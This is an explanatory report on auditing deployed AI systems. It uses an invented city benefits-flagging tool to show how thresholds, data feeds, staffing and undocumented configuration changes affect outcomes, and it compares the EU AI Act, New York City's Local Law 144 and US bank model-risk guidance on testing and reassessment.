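# Auditing deployed AI systems: checking the configuration, use and surrounding process as well as the tested model

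## What a test result covers and what a deployed system adds

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system against stated criteria, ending in a finding that others can rely on. Auditors of a tool already in use usually begin with earlier test results, offered as grounds for trusting the tool. These results often describe only a *model*, the trained component that turns an input into a score, a label, a piece of text or an action. The people affected by the tool deal with a *system*, which includes the model, its data feeds and settings, other software, the screens that staff look at, and the staff and procedures that act on the model's output. Every part of the system except the model can change without retraining, sometimes within hours.

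### A benefits tool and its test

In an invented example, a city uses a tool to find errors in benefit applications. The model gives each application a score between 0 and 1. The tool flags every application that scores above a threshold of 0.7, and a caseworker checks it by hand. Before release, the city ran the tool on 10,000 past applications, of which 1,000 were known to contain an error.

| | Contains an error | Error-free | Total |
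|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 900 | 1,700 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 8,100 | 8,300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of applications with errors that the tool flags, here 800 of 1,000, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of error-free applications that it leaves alone, 8,100 of 9,000, or 90%. A *false positive* is an error-free application that the tool flags, and the test produced 900 of them. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flags that are correct, 800 of 1,700, or 47%. Machine-learning papers use other names for two of these measures. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a paper on models built for fast decisions, calls sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision".

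More than half of the flags are wrong. Error-free applications outnumber faulty ones nine to one, so wrongly flagging 10% of them produces 900 false flags, compared with 800 correct flags from catching 80% of the faulty ones. Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem. The tool handles 8,900 of the 10,000 applications correctly, or 89%, while a tool that never flagged anything would reach 90%.

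### From the form to the payment

Applicants enter their monthly earnings in the city's web form. If the city rewords that question, some people will enter pay before tax where they used to enter pay after tax, and the model will receive different numbers from the same households. After an applicant submits the form, the city's software adds records from other offices, such as payroll returns, and converts everything into the model's inputs. A late file or a changed unit at this step alters the application's score even if the applicant's answers stay the same.

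In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers see a model's risk score when they decide whether to investigate a report of child neglect or maltreatment. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reports that, some time after the county began using the tool, it emerged that a technical glitch had caused some of the model's inputs to be miscalculated in real time.

The model runs only after the data feed. Suppose it gives the man with the new job a score of 0.74. The tool flags him because its threshold is 0.7; at 0.75 it would not. Routing rules, which decide which model, server or person handles a request, send the flag to a particular queue. On a busy day they may also have sent his application to an older copy of the model. The caseworker who opens the file sees whatever the interface displays, which might be a bare number or the mismatch in earnings that raised the score. Office procedure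 sets how long she may spend on the file and whether she can clear a flag alone. A final rule determines whether the city pays the man while it checks his case. If it holds the payment until he sends payslips, he may miss his rent. If it pays during the check, he may never learn that the tool flagged him.

The effect of a deployed system also depends on staff time. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) treats such tools as a chain in which a score triggers an alert, and the alert leads to a service with limited capacity. It concludes that organisations can get better results from their existing tools, without retraining, by setting thresholds to match that capacity. Results can also get worse without any change to the software, for example if a city loses a third of the caseworkers who respond to its tool's alerts about applicants.

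The *configuration* is the set of settings that affect the system's behaviour without retraining, such as thresholds, prompts, filters, routing rules and versions. The *baseline configuration* is the recorded configuration the city used for its test.

### Where the model ends

In systems built on language models, it is less obvious which components belong to the model. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic records and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found no clear, consistent definition of "AI model" or "AI system". For systems based on neural networks, they propose a test that counts as the model only the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that uses them. Under this test, the system prompt (the standing instruction that a company places before every user's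 request), the temperature setting (which governs how the system selects its next words) and any database the system searches are outside the model. A small trained add-on that adjusts the model's parameters is inside it. Filters can be inside or outside, depending on whether someone trained them or wrote them as rules.

A document's title doesn't reliably show whether it covers a model or a whole system. Sun and colleagues point out that OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 and a "System Card" from GPT-4 onward, while Google's "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro describes product-level safety filtering. An auditor who receives a "model evaluation" therefore has to ask what ran during the test. The distinction can also matter in court. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court attributed the fault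 to them rather than to the underlying model because components they had added led the model to produce it.

The definition that Sun and colleagues offer stops at the software: models, an interface and the configuration that connects them. For the benefits tool that is too narrow, since a caseworker decides whether a false flag costs anyone anything. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposal by an independent researcher that nobody has yet tested in practice, uses the wider notion of a "configured system", which also takes in the workflow, the controls around the model and the setting in which it all operates. He writes the expected loss from one kind of failure, per case, as a product of three factors:

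P(failure) × P(harm, given the failure) × average severity of the harm

This formula holds by definition, and it shows how little of the product the city has measured. The test gives the first factor for false flags, which is 900 in 10,000 applications, or 9%. If caseworkers clear two-thirds of false flags before any payment stops, 300 households in every 10,000 lose money wrongly. If a heavier workload means they clear only one-third, the number doubles to 600, with the same model and the same test report. The formula leaves out some harm because, as Srivastava stresses, a system can hurt people while working as intended. For example, a correct flag on a trivial mistake may still delay a family's money for weeks.

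### Three premises behind every test result

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), a function of the model M, the scaffolding S (prompts, memory, search, interface and tools) and the context C (who uses the system, for what task and under what oversight). They imagine two hospitals running an identical model. One passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model, while the other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The answers differ, and no test of the model alone could show which hospital has which behaviour.

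The two hospitals are a thought experiment, but the paper also reports a trial with 180 transcripts, three leading models and four kinds of scaffolding. A prompt designed to help users check the answers raised one model's score on that measure to the top of the scale but had no measurable effect on another's. So testing the scaffolding with only one model is not enough either.

The result does carry over, however, when S and C are fixed and are the same in use as in the test. Much of an auditor's work is finding out whether this is so. The city would like to say that its benefits tool will catch about 80% of errors next month. Sampling error is a minor worry, because with 1,000 faulty applications in the test, chance accounts for roughly two and a half percentage points either way. The claim depends much more on three premises, about the configuration, the population and the use, and any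 of them can be false even if the other two are true.

The counts in the table apply to one configuration, with a threshold of 0.7. If a manager lowers the threshold to 0.6, the tool will catch at least as many errors and raise at least as many false flags, but how many more can't be worked out from the table, only from the individual scores. Srivastava would attach each piece of evidence to a recorded configuration and give it an expiry date, so that a change like this visibly puts the old figures in doubt.

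The population can change even when the system's settings stay the same. Suppose the city introduces a web form that catches simple arithmetic mistakes, and the share of applications with errors falls from 10% to 5%. Even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, 10,000 applications now produce 400 correct flags and 950 false ones, and the positive predictive value drops from 47% to 30%. The remaining errors are probably harder to spot, in which case sensitivity also falls and the positive predictive value drops further.

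The city tested whether the tool finds *errors*, most of which may be honest mistakes. If the fraud team starts to treat a high score as a sign of dishonesty, the 800 correct flags in the test don't support that use, because nobody recorded which of those applicants had meant to deceive.

### Audit, evaluation and monitoring

A pre-release evaluation, such as the city's run on past applications, measures what a model or system can do, and what risks it carries, before anyone depends on it. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) call such evaluations common and valuable, but note that developers mostly run them in controlled settings that leave out the dynamics of real use. The report defines monitoring as any measurement, possibly continuous, made once a system is at least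 partly in operation. Measuring the share of applications flagged each week would qualify, and it might give the first hint of drift, the gradual movement of a system's inputs or outcomes away from those in the test.

Unlike evaluation and monitoring, an audit has criteria and produces a finding. Diakopoulos (2026) explains in *Auditing AI Behavior* that an audit may take place before or after release. It can draw on evaluation results and monitoring records as evidence. Usage of the term is not settled. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, use "auditing" for continuous statistical checking of a live system, which others would call monitoring.

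The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, shows why auditors have to choose their criteria before they measure. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool's false positive rate was higher for Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool was calibrated across groups, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same risk whatever the defendant's race. The two sides had applied different standards to the same data, and further measurement could not have settled which standard to adopt.

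Whether others can rely on the finding depends partly on who produced it. Diakopoulos suggests calling a product team's check of its own product an "evaluation" or "assurance" rather than an audit. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, adopt stricter criteria from aerospace, where audits require an independent external auditor, a traceable process that follows a standard, and evidence gathered at the same level as the fault, so a fault of the whole system calls for a test of the whole system. They reviewed 58 documents on AI audits that examine interactions within one system, between a system and its surroundings, or across several systems. Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard, and over half did not specify an auditor's role. About two-thirds proposed an audit method without applying one, so the figures describe a young research field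 better than the work of professional auditors.

### What existing measures look at

Research on measuring AI systems focuses far more on the model than on the full system. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures from 257 papers, each intended to show whether an AI system meets an ethical principle such as fairness, privacy or transparency. Davis and colleagues report from that study that 57.3% of the measures assessed the model, 42.6% the output, 25.4% the interaction between users and output, 16.2% the data, and only 3% the full system. The shares add up to more than 100% because one measure can cover several components.

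Most of the 3% comes from 15 measures of sustainability, such as total energy consumption, which would not show whether a city wrongly stops people's benefits. Rismani and colleagues also found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users experienced. Their main search covered computing research and ended in August 2023, so companies may test differently in private, and newer work may have changed the proportions.

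Even an audit described as a system audit may test only the model. Davis and colleagues cite a study that was meant to audit systems for classifying melanoma, a skin cancer, but measured only properties of the models, such as sensitivity. The results did not cover how doctors acted on the classifications.

Model tests are still necessary. They help locate faults. If the benefits tool starts to miss errors, rerunning the model on the original 10,000 applications will show whether the model or something around it has changed. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), tests of a model's separate abilities similarly help explain failures and guide improvements, while tests of complete workflows inform the decision to deploy. Tests before release can also cover rare and dangerous situations before anyone is exposed to them.

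Another advantage of tests is that the right answers are known. The city's test had them for all 10,000 applications, including the 8,300 that the tool did not flag. Once the tool is live, caseworkers check only the flagged applications. The errors that the tool misses then go undetected, so the city can no longer work out the tool's sensitivity from ordinary records.

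## What the rules require to be tested, monitored and tested again

Unless a rule requires it, a city might not do the extra work needed to find out how many errors the benefits tool now misses. The EU's AI Act, New York City's Local Law 144 on hiring tools and the guidance that US regulators give banks all cover testing, but they differ on what to test, who must do it and what makes an old result out of date.

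| | Object | Responsible party | Timing | Trigger for reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An AI system with a stated purpose | Mainly the provider, with duties for the deployer | Before release, then throughout use | A "substantial modification" |
| Local Law 144 | A hiring tool's results by sex, race and ethnicity | The employer, through an independent auditor | Within the year before use | The passing of a year |
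| US bank guidance of 2026 | A quantitative model and its use | The bank | Usually before first use, then as the bank judges | No fixed trigger |

### The EU AI Act's dates and its exemption for older systems

The AI Act places most duties on the *provider*. This is the party that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. The *deployer* uses the system in its own work. If the city bought its benefits tool from a software company, the company is the provider and the city is the deployer. A city that commissioned the tool and runs it under its own name is both.

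The heaviest duties apply to *high-risk* systems. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including hiring, education, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits, so a European city's benefits tool would very probably qualify. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as medical devices and toys. A system is also high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside check before sale.

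These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for Annex I products. In July 2026, the EU postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, as set out in EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It did so mainly because the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were late. The European Commission had wanted the start to depend on its own decision that the standards were ready, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) recounts. The postponement does not name the articles on conformity assessment and post-market monitoring, which have nominally applied since August 2026. But those articles have nothing to apply to yet, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are postponed.

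Under the amended Article 111(2), high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the relevant date are exempt from the Act unless they later undergo "significant changes in their designs". The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a provider that lawfully sold one copy before the date can keep selling identical copies without meeting the new requirements. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 even if the design never changes.

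Summaries of this rule can mislead. Cooley, a law firm, lists 2 August 2030 as the new deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities use. But the date appears in the paragraph on older systems, so a city that puts a newly developed benefits tool into service in 2028 would have to comply from the first day. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the trigger for losing the exemption as a system being "substantially modified", which is close to a term that the Act defines separately. Recital 177 of the original Act, a non-binding explanatory passage, gives that reading some support by treating the two ideas as equivalent in substance. The recital mentions changes of purpose as well as design, but Article 111(2) mentions only design, so it is uncertain whether an old tool loses its exemption when its owner gives it a new purpose without changing the software.

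### What the provider must test and record

Article 9 requires the provider to set up a risk management system and repeat the process throughout the AI system's life. The provider must identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for the intended use and for reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must add risks found through monitoring after release, and take measures against them. It must also test the AI system before release, against metrics and thresholds set in advance and appropriate to its purpose. For the benefits tool, one such criterion would be "at least 75% sensitivity and at least 88% specificity". The Act does not supply these numbers, so an auditor has to judge whether the provider's are defensible.

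Under Article 15, a high-risk system must have a level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that suits its purpose, and must perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must declare the accuracy levels, and the metrics used to measure them, in the instructions for use. An auditor can then compare the declared levels with the system's results in service.

Article 12 requires that the system be able to log events automatically, in a way that helps people spot risks and substantial modifications and monitor its operation. Except for remote biometric identification, the Act leaves the content of the logs largely open, so a log might show every applicant's score but not the threshold in force that day. Unless other law sets a different period, providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, so an auditor who visits once a year may find that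 half the year's records have been deleted.

Before release, the provider puts the system through a *conformity assessment*, a formal check that it meets these requirements. For most Annex III uses, including public benefits, the provider does the assessment itself, which makes it assurance rather than an audit in the usage Diakopoulos suggests. Some biometric systems need a *notified body*, an independent organisation designated by a member state for such checks. AI in regulated products goes through the product's existing procedure, with the Act's requirements added. A notified body's certificate for an Annex III system lasts at most four years before it needs renewal. A provider's check of its own system has no expiry date, so the rule on later changes matters more.

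### When a change counts as a substantial modification

Article 3(23) defines a *substantial modification* as a change to an AI system after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the system stays with its current deployer and the provider sells no more copies.

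Suppose the benefits tool's threshold moves from 0.7 to 0.6. If the provider tested every setting from 0.5 to 0.8 and described the results in its assessment, it foresaw the change and need not repeat the assessment. If it tested only 0.7, whether it must repeat the assessment depends on whether the change affects compliance. The lower threshold will probably produce more false flags. If specificity drops from the declared 90% to 80%, the provider could hardly claim that its accuracy statement still holds. A drop to 89% is harder to classify, because the definition sets no numerical limit. The Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on how to apply the definition.

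Other changes that weaken old test evidence probably fall outside the definition. After the city introduced its new web form, a larger share of the flags was wrong, but the applications had changed, not the AI system. The Act leaves such cases to monitoring.

Article 43(4) lets providers plan some changes in advance for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. US regulators accept similar plans for medical devices.

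For example, the benefits tool's provider might plan to retrain the model every three months on caseworkers' findings. The plan could keep the same inputs and allow a new version into service only if it reaches 78% sensitivity and 89% specificity on a fixed set of applications. A version that meets the plan needs no new assessment. If the provider also adds applicants' bank records, which the plan did not include, it needs a new assessment if the added data affect compliance. Caseworkers check only flagged applications, so each version is trained mostly on cases that the previous version flagged. Article 15 requires providers of such systems to reduce the risk of biased outputs feeding back into later inputs.

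The exemption covers only systems that keep learning, but the general definition also excludes changes that the provider "foresaw or planned". A provider of a fixed model can therefore plan ahead too, for instance by assessing a range of thresholds. A vague plan would defeat the purpose, because a provider that plans only for "periodic improvements" has not assessed any particular one. An auditor should not accept that phrase in the documentation as evidence that a specific change was planned.

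### When the deployer becomes the provider

Under Article 25(1), a deployer takes on the provider's full duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a substantial modification to one that remains high-risk, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer does the last of these when it adapts a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants. The employer must then test the chatbot for hiring, which the chatbot's maker may never have done.

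The benefits tool was probably high-risk from the start, so the city is responsible for a new conformity assessment only if it has made a substantial modification. The provider designed and assessed the tool to find errors, so using the scores to look for fraud seems to change its purpose. However, the Act defines "intended purpose" as the use that the *provider* intends, as stated in its instructions and other materials. One could therefore argue that a city which quietly puts the scores to a new use has left that purpose unchanged and has only broken the instructions, which Article 26 forbids.

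A deployer in this position needs information that only the original provider has. The 2026 amendment specifies that the original provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, the system's known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. According to the text on EUR-Lex, a refusal can now lead to a fine. The duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. The employer with the chatbot should therefore read the terms of use before it starts, since it may take on all the duties without getting the documents.

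Providers of high-risk systems that use other companies' components must agree in writing with those suppliers on the information, technical access and help they will receive. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

### Monitoring by deployers and providers

Article 26 sets out the deployer's routine work. The city must follow the instructions for use, assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and make sure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must monitor the tool's operation and pass information to the provider where relevant. If it has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

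Under Article 72, the provider has a broader duty and must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to judge whether it still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, this includes how the system interacts with other AI systems. The provider works from a written monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation.

The plan is still compulsory, but the rules for its template have changed. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template by 2 February 2026. The amended Article 72(3) instead requires guidance that includes a template by 2 September 2027, and the amendment's recitals call the template voluntary. *Article 72*, a page on the unofficial website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, prints the new and old paragraphs back to back without marking which is which, so readers can easily pick up the wrong version.

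Access to data matters more than the template. The benefits tool's provider can't calculate how many flags were correct unless the city sends it the caseworkers' findings. Article 72 allows for data from deployers, and Article 26 obliges deployers to inform providers where relevant, but neither specifies what the city must send or how often. An auditor should look for those terms in the contract.

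### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 is much narrower. It covers automated tools that employers in the city use to screen job candidates or choose staff for promotion, and the city has enforced it since July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if it has had an independent bias audit within the previous year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

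The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that, under the city's rules, a tool meets this test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people reached on other grounds. Whether the law covers a tool therefore depends on how recruiters use its output, which the audit doesn't examine.

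Its central measure is the *impact ratio*:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

The selection rate is the share of a group's members whom the tool moves forward. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead uses a *scoring rate*, which is the share of the group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The auditor then divides this rate by the highest scoring rate of any group. Auditors make these calculations by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

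The choice between the two rates can greatly change the result. Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply for a job and a tool scores them all. Of the 500 people above the median, 310 are men and 190 are women, so the scoring rates are 51.7% and 47.5%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, 75 men and 25 women, the selection rates are 12.5% and 6.25%, and the ratio is 0.50. An audit based on the median would give 0.92 whatever threshold the employer used.

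Neither figure would make the tool unlawful under Local Law 144, which sets no minimum ratio. US federal guidelines on hiring, by contrast, treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 also does not require a new audit before the year is over if the model version, threshold or pool of applicants changes, although the results can become outdated sooner. An employer that has never used the tool may rely on an audit of other employers' data, in which case its first published figures cover none of its own applicants.

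Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the responsible agency, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, covering July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential violations. They also placed test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. DLA Piper adds that the department had not used its own formal workbook for these reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

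These figures do not measure how many employers break the law. The 17 items are potential violations that nobody has fully investigated, and one company may account for several. The sample also came from lists of companies that had published an audit, so it left out those that published nothing, where the worst cases may be. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department did not routinely check audit dates either, so it largely failed to monitor the law's only trigger for a new test. The department has since agreed to monitor the yearly requirement. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to look for violations beyond those that people complain about.

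Few audits exist to check. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every one they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits. The companies concerned made up about 2% of the Fortune 500. Some of the other companies may not use such tools in New York, or may have concluded that theirs fall outside the law's definition. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had not effectively established an auditing regime, in part because it leaves key terms unclear, including this definition.

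### US guidance on models in banks

US bank regulators wrote about the misuse of sound models long before the current AI laws. Their best-known text is *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued jointly with the Federal Reserve, where it was known as SR 11-7. It defined a model broadly, as having an input component that delivers data, a processing component that produces estimates, and a reporting component that turns those estimates into business information. In the benefits tool, that definition would cover the data feed and the caseworker's screen.

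The guidance named two main sources of risk. A model may contain errors, or a bank may use a correct model wrongly. The second risk grows when a bank uses a model outside the environment it was designed for. A bank may do this on purpose, for example by applying a car-loan model to small-business loans, or without noticing, because its customers or the market have changed. The EU's definition of substantial modification doesn't cover changes in customers or the market, because it starts from a change to the system itself.

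As a remedy, the guidance called for monitoring. Banks were to check whether changes in products, clients or markets meant a model needed adjusting or replacing, and whether any use beyond its original scope was valid. They were to review each model at least once a year and validate material changes. They were also to track overrides, the cases in which staff set aside a model's output, because a high rate may mean that the model needs revision.

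On 17 April 2026 the regulators withdrew this text and replaced it with a shorter one, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). The new guidance keeps the point that a sound model can be risky if a bank misapplies it. A bank that extends a model beyond its original application should consider further analysis and review its controls. Monitoring still means checking whether the model performs as expected when products, clients, data and markets change, and it also covers models bought from vendors.

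The new text no longer includes a yearly review. The bank now decides how often to review a model, based on the model's nature and *materiality*. Materiality depends on the model's purpose and how much the bank's decisions rely on it. The text also replaces the three-part definition of a model with one that excludes simple rule-based software. A routing rule is therefore not a model, even though it may decide which model a customer's application reaches.

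The new guidance is weaker and narrower in other ways. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced it, says the guidance is expected to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets and that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism. A footnote in the guidance adds that regulators may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. Auditors can use the guidance as criteria, but they can't report a departure from it as a breach in itself.

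It does not cover generative AI or *agentic* AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). The regulators called them too new and fast-changing to include, and planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of them. A bank must therefore rely on its general risk management for a chatbot that explains credit refusals to customers, even though its statistical credit model is covered.

### The White House accord

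The newest commitments are voluntary and cover six AI developers. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, which puts into practice an accord from September 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies are due to hire auditors a month before the deadline for those standards, and the announced deadlines do not specify whether the auditors will examine models, finished products or only company procedures. The commitments do not cover the many organisations that use the companies' models.

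### Do these rules audit a snapshot?

Critics object that rules of this kind require a check of only one component at one moment, yet give the impression that the whole system has been checked. The objection applies most clearly to Local Law 144, which requires a ratio calculated from past or test data and lets a year pass before anyone has to calculate it again. Gerchick et al. note that advocates, journalists, researchers and even auditors who have carried out these audits have argued that they are not holistic evaluations. The bank guidance avoids part of the objection because it also covers models in use, but since April it has left almost every decision about how often to check them to the bank.

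Defenders of the AI Act can fairly reply that its high-risk duties attach to systems and their purposes. The same language model can be used in a high-risk hiring tool and in a recipe app that is not high-risk. The Act regulates general-purpose models in a separate chapter, but complying with that chapter doesn't excuse the hiring tool's provider from testing the tool. The high-risk duties also continue after release, through risk management, logging, monitoring and the rule on substantial modifications. Vishwarupe and colleagues argued that tests of a model alone cannot show how it will behave in a particular deployment, and the Act's high-risk requirements are consistent with that view.

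The reply is more convincing about what must be assessed than about when it must be assessed again. For most Annex III uses, the provider does its own conformity assessment and is the first to judge whether a later change is substantial. If it decides that a change is minor, outsiders may not learn of the decision unless an authority asks. If repeating the assessment would be expensive, the provider has a reason to judge its changes minor.

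The Act defines an AI system as "machine-based", which leaves out the caseworkers who check its flags. If the city loses half of them and the rest catch fewer false flags, more households will wrongly lose money. But because nobody has modified the AI system, the change doesn't require the provider to reassess it.

Article 27 partly fills this gap. Before public bodies and some private companies use most Annex III systems, they must assess the effects on fundamental rights. The assessment describes the process in which they will use the system, the people it is likely to affect, the risks to those people and the arrangements for human oversight. They must update the assessment if any of these change, and losing half the reviewing staff would seem to be such a change. But the article requires only an updated description, so a city could comply without counting how many false flags its caseworkers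 still catch.

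## Establishing what is running and who can show it

A city can update its written description of the benefits tool without checking that the description is true, so someone has to find out what the city is running now before an auditor can judge whether the old test evidence still applies. The auditor maps the path from an application to its consequence, decides how much of that path the audit covers, and lists every component and setting on it. The auditor then recovers the baseline configuration, compares it with the live one, and follows a sample of real decisions through the logs to check the written records.

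### Drawing the path and setting the boundary

The path is easiest to draw backwards from the consequence, which for the benefits tool is a held payment. The auditor asks which rule triggered the hold and who could have released the payment, then works back through the caseworker's screen, the queue, the threshold and the model to the question on the web form. Staff who know one stretch of the path often know little about the next, so the auditor has to interview several people and should expect their accounts to conflict.

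The *audit boundary* separates the parts that the audit examines from those it takes as given. A workable rule is to include a part if the city or one of its suppliers controls it and a change to it could alter who gets flagged or what happens to them afterwards. Under this rule, the audit covers the software that reads employers' payroll returns but not the employers themselves. For anything outside the boundary, the auditor checks only what crosses it, for example whether the payroll file arrives on time and in the expected units.

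Laws do not always specify what an audit must cover. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules for New York's Local Law 144 do not specify whether a bias audit covers the hiring tool alone, the whole decision process or some part of it. Two competent auditors could therefore examine different things and both call their work a bias audit. Auditors can address this by writing down what the audit covers and what it leaves out. The team that audited the hiring platform Pymetrics, one of the cases Davis and colleagues reviewed, limited its work to a single product and wrote that understanding what it was *not* auditing was just as important.

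### Listing the parts and recovering the baseline

For each part inside the boundary, the inventory lists the name, the current version or value, where the system stores it, the date of the last change and the owner. The owner is the person who can change the part and would know if it had changed. If two people each think the other is responsible for the missing-value rule, the auditor records the lack of a clear owner as a finding.

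The auditor should take values from the running system, because manuals go out of date. The auditor reads the threshold from the settings file on the live server and identifies the model by its *checksum*, a short code calculated from a file's contents that in practice changes whenever the file does. It is easy to overlook settings that nobody chose, such as default values and fallback rules for when another office's computer fails to respond. For a system built on a language model, the list should also include the system prompt, the temperature and the version of any database that the model searches.

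Recovering the baseline configuration can take longer than listing the live one, since many test reports give results without settings. The auditor may have to reconstruct it from the script that ran the test, the history of the settings file and old emails to the supplier. To check the recovered configuration, the auditor runs it on the original 10,000 applications. It should produce the same score for each application, and so the same 800 correct and 900 false flags. If the scores differ, some setting is still wrong. If nobody can reproduce them, the tested configuration remains unknown, and no comparison with the live system can show that the test results still apply.

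### Comparing the baseline with the live system

Suppose the auditor of the benefits tool obtains the following comparison.

| | Baseline, used in the test | Live, on the day of the audit | Record of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | 2.3 | 2.3, same checksum | No change |
| Threshold | 0.7 | 0.7 | No change |
| Data feed | Monthly payroll file | Weekly payroll file | Approved in March |
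| Missing-value rule | No payroll record: caseworker checks the application, no score | No payroll record: earnings count as zero | None |
| Screen shown to staff | None, as no staff took part | Score and main reason | Approved at launch |
| Type of case | New applications | New applications and yearly renewals | None |

The missing-value rule and the type of case have changed without any record. The first change probably produces false flags. If an applicant truthfully declares earnings of $1,200 a month and the employer files late, the model now receives payroll earnings of zero, and the $1,200 mismatch raises the score. The old test can't show how often this happens, because every application in it had a payroll record.

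Suppose that 600 of every 10,000 live applications lack a payroll record, that 540 of these are error-free, and that the tool wrongly flags half of the 540. This group would then produce 270 false flags, compared with the 54 predicted by the test's 10% rate. If the tool performs on the other applications as it did in the test, the total number of false flags would rise from 900 to 1,116. The "half" is a guess, but the auditor can replace it with a count by asking caseworkers to check a sample of applications without payroll records, both flagged and unflagged.

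In the second undocumented change, someone used a routing rule to send yearly renewals through the tool, perhaps to clear a backlog. The test contained no renewals, so its figures of 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity don't cover them. The tool may do better on renewals because the city already knows the households, or worse if renewals contain different kinds of errors. The city won't have evidence either way until it tests the tool on past renewals.

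Both changes also affect what the auditor can conclude from the rows that match. If staff can alter the live system without leaving a record, a threshold of 0.7 on the day of the audit doesn't establish that it was 0.7 in May. A record also doesn't establish that a change was safe. The approval in March shows that a manager agreed to the weekly payroll file, but the auditor still has to ask whether anyone reran the test with it. The screen has no baseline because the city's test used past applications and no caseworkers, so the test provides no evidence about how staff respond to what they see.

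### Tracing real decisions through the logs

The comparison covers one day, so to find out what ran on other days, the auditor picks past decisions and follows each from the form to the payment. Financial auditors have an established version of this, the *walkthrough*. Under *AS 2201*, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for audits of companies' financial controls, the auditor follows one transaction from its origin until it appears in the company's financial records, using the same documents and computer systems as the staff. At each important point, the auditor asks staff what the procedure requires of them.

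The standard also ranks types of evidence, from weakest to strongest: asking someone, watching the work, inspecting documents and performing the control again. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control works. For the threshold, a manager's assurance that "it has always been 0.7" would be the weakest evidence, and a dated entry in the change log would be better. For the strongest evidence, the auditor can run the stored inputs of a real application through the recorded configuration and check whether the same score and flag come out.

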